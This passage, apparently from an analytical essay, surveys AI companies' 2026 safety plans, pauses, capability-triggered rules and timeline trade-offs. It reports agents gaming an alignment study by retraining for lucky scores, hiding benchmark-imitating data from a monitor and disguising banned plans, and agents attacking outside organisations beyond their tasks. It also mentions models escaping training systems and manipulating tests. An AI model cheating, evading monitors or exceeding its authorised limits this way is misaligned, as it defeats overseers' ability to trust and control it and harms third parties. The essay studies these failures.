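The study also tested bootstrapping by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

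This is encouraging, particularly because the agent could write training data but could not change the training method. But the step up was small, since the two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a difference of about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. The early version had also already received some alignment training. A chain of such steps might lead a long way if each successor were this close to the model aligning it and the audit remained a good test. At ten times the pace, seven weeks of progress would take about five days, so the agents' 60 hours would take about half the time available for each step.

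### Research that no benchmark can score

The study worked because each fault had a test that a computer could score. Some of the hardest alignment problems have no such test, including how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is most dangerous on problems like these, because people may accept an AI's mistakes without noticing them. The agents might produce such research ten times as fast, but people would still need time to judge it and could judge it badly if they rushed.

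Even on problems with a score, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents wrote training data that imitated the benchmarks while trying to hide this from the monitor, or disguised a banned plan to get it approved. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the study reported. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, which future models may not do.

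Chen and colleagues also explain why alignment might improve more slowly than capability. In their study, an agent could try an idea in half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked by itself for days. Each agent tried about 30 methods for each fault, which would take three months one after another if each trial needed three days. Running more trials at once would help, but agents would have fewer chances to learn from one result before trying the next. Capabilities research gets feedback more easily, so AI could speed it up more than alignment research, even if the same model did both.

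Other failures have no benchmark because nobody has noticed them. In an assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. Automated researchers can now work on the fault, but only because it first caused an incident. The August study is good evidence that AI can speed up fixing a fault once someone has built a test for it, but it does not show that AI can speed up discovering the fault or deciding how to measure it.

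### Noticing and slowing down

Events in the summer of 2026 tested whether the companies would notice serious problems and slow down, as their plans require. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in ways their task did not require. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents.

The companies were slow to notice attacks by their own models. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers in the July incident on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim had disclosed it, according to its technical report. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in incidents going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency, though it may have found the breaches some time earlier. Still, if a company took three months to notice a fault and three more to fix it, progress at ten times the old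 pace would raise software efficiency about 180-fold before the fix was ready.

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work once they learned of the incidents. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* explains that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models involving tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

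OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the best example of the rule that Albanie described, since OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model and dropped the release because of it. The delay to its public releases was short, with GPT-6.2 Astra following in November, though that release alone does not show whether OpenAI had removed the cause of the problem.

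Anthropic's account of its own incidents is less reassuring, because the company could not identify a single root cause. It found that what it called biased reasoning had become less common in its later models, and it offered some evidence that changes to its training were responsible. This account is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares predicted than to NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire.

### "An extra year or two"

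In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had changed his mind about the pace of development. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that a group of agents as misaligned as those in the July incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He therefore asked companies to slow down, without halting training, so that safety work could catch up.

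Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers. He thought this had since changed. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted companies to spend the extra time on alignment, interpretability, testing, and running their systems more carefully.

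Amodei therefore admits in the essay that the equal speed-up is not happening by itself, at least not reliably enough. He first proposed that each leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. His other two proposals were that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek an agreement with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". Google DeepMind also supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

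On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the pretraining delay, and that Anthropic had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, and the company was moving over 100 more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). These transfers directly address the balance between capabilities and safety research.

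Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security teams can use the model during that time if Anthropic judges it safe to run internally. If new models arrived every ten weeks, safety teams would have the best model to themselves for a fifth of the time.

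*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced these steps, also set out principles for a law, including a longer wait of 60 to 90 days that the authorities could extend. The difference adds up over several models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed, optimistically in his view, that Claude would reach the level he fears six generations after self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would then total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei had asked for.

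Even these totals are upper limits on the time gained, since developers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Häggström thought the danger called for stopping altogether. Amodei addressed that view in general terms, writing that a halt was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He described the 14 days as a small first step, and the company may lengthen the wait.

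Outsiders can check only some of this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defending the company's redactions from METR's report. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the promise to admit evaluators but wrote that companies were not giving them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

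Outsiders may also disagree with Anthropic about whether it has crossed one of its own thresholds. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and in September the company had not found the sustained doubling it was looking for. After METR's report in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, according to a quote in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

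Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. In his post on the second essay, thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained why he thought Anthropic could build it safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong. Anthropic will have to make a similar but smaller judgment in January when it decides on pretraining, because it has said it will wait longer if its safety and security work has not progressed enough.

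## What the agendas should change if the assumptions are wrong

A company that delays a model must decide which safety research to do with the extra time. The best choice depends on how its assumptions might fail. Advanced AI could arrive sooner or later than expected, its abilities could increase suddenly, or a new kind of AI could replace the current one. Each failure would hurt the three companies' plans differently.

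### If AI arrives late

Shah and colleagues considered what would happen if progress became very slow before AI could cause severe harm. Much of Google DeepMind's research would become less relevant, but they argued that the plan would fail "relatively gracefully" because the danger would shrink too.

This is true only if progress stops below the dangerous level. OpenAI already puts GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber risk, so if progress stopped in December 2026, companies would still need their safeguards against hackers. Slower developers would also catch up, and Shah and colleagues point out that an attacker can switch to whichever system has the weakest protections.

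If advanced AI arrived ten or twenty years later than expected, dangerous systems would still come. Work fitted to current models, such as the probes that detect misuse of Gemini, would lose much of its value as those models went out of use. Slower research would become more valuable, including the formal methods and basic science that Google DeepMind treats as longer-term bets. Shah and colleagues also mention agent foundations, which studies in the abstract how a capable agent would reason and choose. Researchers would also have time to study goal drift, which their plan defers.

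If advanced AI arrived later than assumed, Anthropic would suffer most, though mainly in reputation. It gave governments a date, whereas Google DeepMind only called a date plausible. OpenAI would have to wait longer for its automated researcher, but the problem it wants the researcher to solve would be less urgent.

### If AI arrives early

The early arrival of advanced AI would favour measures that a company can use at once, such as monitoring, restricted access and secure training environments. Projects that need several years would lose value. Albanie told Filan that Google DeepMind's varied research portfolio would "collapse or concentrate" depending on how AI developed.

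Most of the quick measures stop a misaligned model from doing harm but do not align it, so they cannot supply the aligned model that bootstrapping must start from. A contained model might do mediocre work or sabotage the research in ways that reviewers miss. A company short of time could therefore have a model that is safe enough for ordinary tasks but cannot be trusted with alignment research.

OpenAI would suffer most, because it wants its automated researcher to work on alignment first. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that during research the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on security and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach). If an AI that could replace OpenAI's researchers arrived in 2027, the company might have to confine it just when the plan required people to trust the AI's results.

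### If capabilities jump

A jump in capability would reduce the value of evidence from weaker models, including small experiments, performance trends and lessons from earlier releases. Companies would need protections that do not depend on guessing how capable the next model will be. OpenAI has adopted one such protection since the summer's incidents. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the training system. A large enough jump could still produce a model that escapes where earlier ones failed.

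A large jump in capabilities would hurt Google DeepMind most, because it uses approximate continuity to justify what it leaves out of its agenda as well as how it tests. Shah and colleagues deferred the risks of superintelligence because they expected to see them coming and have time to respond. After a jump, the company would face all the deferred problems at once, and it would be too late to start most of the research it had put off. It should therefore hedge against a jump before there is any sign of one.

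### If a new paradigm takes over

Shah and colleagues wrote that if AI developers abandoned the current paradigm, many of Google DeepMind's plans would no longer be appropriate and the company would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. They define the paradigm loosely, so this might not happen often. LeCun's alternative to language models would probably still use large amounts of data and compute to learn, so it could count as part of the current paradigm. But it could still make particular safety methods unusable. For example, developers cannot monitor a model's written reasoning if the model does not reason in words.

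Filan asked Albanie about AI designed as an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which would update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Albanie thought this would require "pretty heavy revisiting" of some parts of the plan, because they rely on concepts from machine learning. Filan suggested that amplified oversight might still apply, since such a system could treat human feedback as evidence about what people want, and Albanie agreed. Research into what feedback people should give may therefore be more likely to stay useful after a change of paradigm than research into how to train a neural network on it.

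Misuse safeguards also depend on the assumption that dangerous abilities will appear in frontier models from a few large developers. Shah and colleagues note that these abilities might instead come from combining several components that are each easy to reproduce. An attacker could then rebuild any component that a company had protected. Work on making society harder to attack, such as using AI to patch vulnerable software, would become more valuable because it protects people no matter which system the attacker uses.

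Agent foundations would also gain, since it assumes no particular AI design. Anthropic would probably lose the most, because its best hope for the harder alignment scenarios was reverse-engineering neural networks, and it justifies staying near the frontier partly by the need to study the largest models. If the frontier moved to a different kind of AI, much of that work would not carry over.

### Choosing between two projects

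Suppose a safety team can choose between a one-year project worth 1 and a six-year project worth 4, and that each is worth nothing unless the team finishes it before very capable AI arrives. Assume that such AI will not arrive within a year, and call the chance that it arrives in the five years after that *p*. The long project is then worth 4 × (1 − *p*) on average, so it is the better bet only when *p* is below 0.75.

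A 50% chance of early arrival is therefore not enough reason to drop the long project. Metaculus's July median for the first general AI system is October 2032, a little under six years from December 2026. Someone who accepted that forecast would put *p* at about a half, making the long project worth about twice as much as the short one.

If the long project had only a 50% chance of working, the threshold for *p* would fall to 0.5. But an unfinished project may have some value, especially if AI researchers can complete it. If the finished project were certain to work, and an unfinished one were worth 0.5 when AI arrived early, the threshold would rise to about 0.86.

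A company can also do both. The first few researchers on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the next few, so suppose that a project needs four times as many staff to produce twice the value. The best division of staff then changes gradually with *p*:

| Chance that AI arrives between years one and six | Best share of staff on the six-year project |
|---|---|
| 20% | 91% |
| 50% | 80% |
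| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 14% |

On these numbers, a safety team should do some long-term work unless early arrival is certain. One company might still reasonably do none, because returns diminish with the total work done across the field. Google DeepMind could concentrate on work that requires access to frontier models and leave agent foundations to universities and nonprofits, if somebody funds it.

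There is a good argument for putting more weight on short timelines. If AI arrives in three years, a team may be one of the few with anything ready, whereas in twenty years many other researchers will have worked on the problem and one team's contribution will matter less. Suppose a finished project counts *w* times as much when AI arrives early. The short project is then worth *pw* + (1 − *p*), and the long project is better only when *p* is below 3/(3 + *w*). This threshold is still 0.75 if *w* is 1, but falls to 0.5 if *w* is 3 and 0.25 if *w* is 9.

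This could reverse the choice for someone who accepts the Metaculus date. However, *w* might be below 1 if very short timelines left too little time for any project to affect the outcome. The extra researchers in a slower world will help with long-term problems only if somebody has trained them and started the work.

### The costs of being early and late

A company that plans for advanced AI to arrive earlier than it does will have neglected long-term research and may have wasted some of its short-term work. Shah and colleagues warn that researchers who prepare for risks on limited evidence may study measures that turn out to be impractical, disproportionate or unnecessary.

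Anthropic will also lose credibility if powerful AI has not arrived by the middle of 2027. Officials who remember its forecast may discount its next warning, even if that warning rests on better evidence. People who never gave a date could lose credibility too.

The third harm is racing. If a company believes that its rivals are eighteen months from powerful AI, a six-month pause looks much more damaging than it would with ten years to go. Anthropic argues in its safety policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A short timeline makes this argument more persuasive, and companies that act on it can make powerful AI arrive sooner.

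A company that expects powerful AI later than it arrives may need safeguards that it can't produce quickly. When Anthropic (2026) explained the latest major revision of its policy, it cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. A company that discovered it needed this level of security within a year would have to stop or proceed without it. Legislation and tests for dangerous abilities also take years to develop.

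If advanced AI arrives later than a company expects, the company loses some years of other work by having done too much short-term research. If it arrives sooner, missing safeguards could lead to irreversible harm. Companies should therefore prepare safeguards as if advanced AI were near, but they should not treat the forecast as a reason to build it faster, because a race cannot be undone either. This is hard for a company whose researchers, investors and lobbyists all use the same forecast.

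### Rules triggered by capability

Companies can rely less on dates by tying safeguards to what their models can do. Anthropic introduced such rules in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add strict safeguards, whether this happened in 2025 or 2035. It activated these safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, in May 2025. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

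Companies still need forecasts under rules like these, but the rules make them shorter-range and more specific. If a safeguard takes a year to build, the company has to know whether its models will need it in a year, but not when AGI will arrive. Google DeepMind plans its safeguards this way, using forecasts of when a model will reach each threshold.

A company can schedule its tests by progress too. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company decided in 2024 to run full assessments after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made since a model's main training. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute rises ninefold, so a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. At twice that pace it would take less than four months, and at ten times that pace about three weeks.

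The schedule therefore tightens without anyone predicting the acceleration. But Anthropic previously used a three-month interval and abandoned it because teams had to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Doubling the pace of progress would almost bring that problem back. Anthropic's current policy uses the calendar again, with a risk report every three to six months and extra analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model.

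The three companies use different triggers and say different things about stopping:

| Company | What triggers a response | What the company does | What it says about stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | Maintains safeguards it can provide alone, and recommends stronger ones for the whole industry | Promises to delay only in cases that depend on its competitors, but would "strongly consider" it in others |
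| Google DeepMind | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Restricts access to the ability and protects the model's weights | Albanie expects a halt if the company cannot make a strong safety case |
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels of risk, and a safety review before each stage of development | Adds monitoring and limits access | Has paused training and held back a model, and decides for itself when to do so |

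In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework, which defines the High and Critical levels. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, a substantial amount for a company short of chips.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's original policy included a pledge to pause training if the company could not meet its safety requirements in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge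 in February 2026.

Anthropic said it eased its safety restrictions because the evidence that a model had crossed a threshold was often too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also saw little point in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

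The pledge was always weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second extended this to cases where a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause under the old policy, and they concluded that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honor. But they worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return.

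In its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay only under narrow conditions. The model must be able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and Anthropic must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic instead promises to match those measures.

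This makes the rule depend on forecasting again. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to judge its own models. Now it must also predict when its rivals will build theirs to decide whether it has to delay, and it has much less information about them. The rule is least likely to apply when a delay would be most useful, because Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence of a lead when several companies are close together and progress is fast.

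Anthropic has done more than the rule requires. In November 2026 it postponed pretraining its next model even though its competitors were still building theirs. This weakens the claim that a single company cannot slow down, though a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that the original policy implied.

### What the rules still assume

A trigger works only if the company detects a dangerous ability before that ability causes harm. If AI arrives later than the safety plan assumes, the rules go unused for longer, with little downside. If it arrives earlier, a model may cross a threshold before the safeguards exist. If capabilities jump, a model may cross the threshold between tests, and if the paradigm changes, the tests may measure the wrong things.

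The company also has to anticipate the danger. Albanie agreed with Filan that misuse safeguards would be weaker if an AI helped people find and exploit a vulnerability that the AI's developers did not know about. He said the company has to keep looking for new risks, because its threat models do not cover them automatically. A company's thresholds can also omit a known danger. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy removed the references to cyber operations, which the old version had listed for assessment. Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations.

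Test results can be unclear or arrive too late. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer easily argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. It also found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

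The threshold for automated research has the same problem. Anthropic counts it as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons likely to involve automation. METR's estimate for Anthropic was just short of a doubling, but the margin of error was too wide to tell whether the threshold had been crossed. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold concerns the overall pace. If other sources of progress slowed by half while AI doubled what remained, the overall pace would stay the same and the threshold would not be crossed, even though the company would depend heavily on AI for its research. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. It admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

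Models may also behave differently when tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, which would make good results less reassuring as models approach the ability to take over. Companies also have a financial reason to interpret unclear results favourably. Williams and Freund identify this as a flaw in the old policy, since declaring a threshold crossed could have forced Anthropic to pause.

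Finally, testing itself can cause harm. According to METR's August report, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. A rule that requires a company to test first and add safeguards afterwards cannot prevent such harm. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before its release.

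Companies can rely less on detection by requiring evidence that a model is safe instead of waiting for evidence that it is dangerous. Anthropic moved in this direction in 2024 by requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It added the biological safeguards in May 2025 without being certain they were necessary. OpenAI now uses safety cases and asks for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It says these requirements slow its releases.
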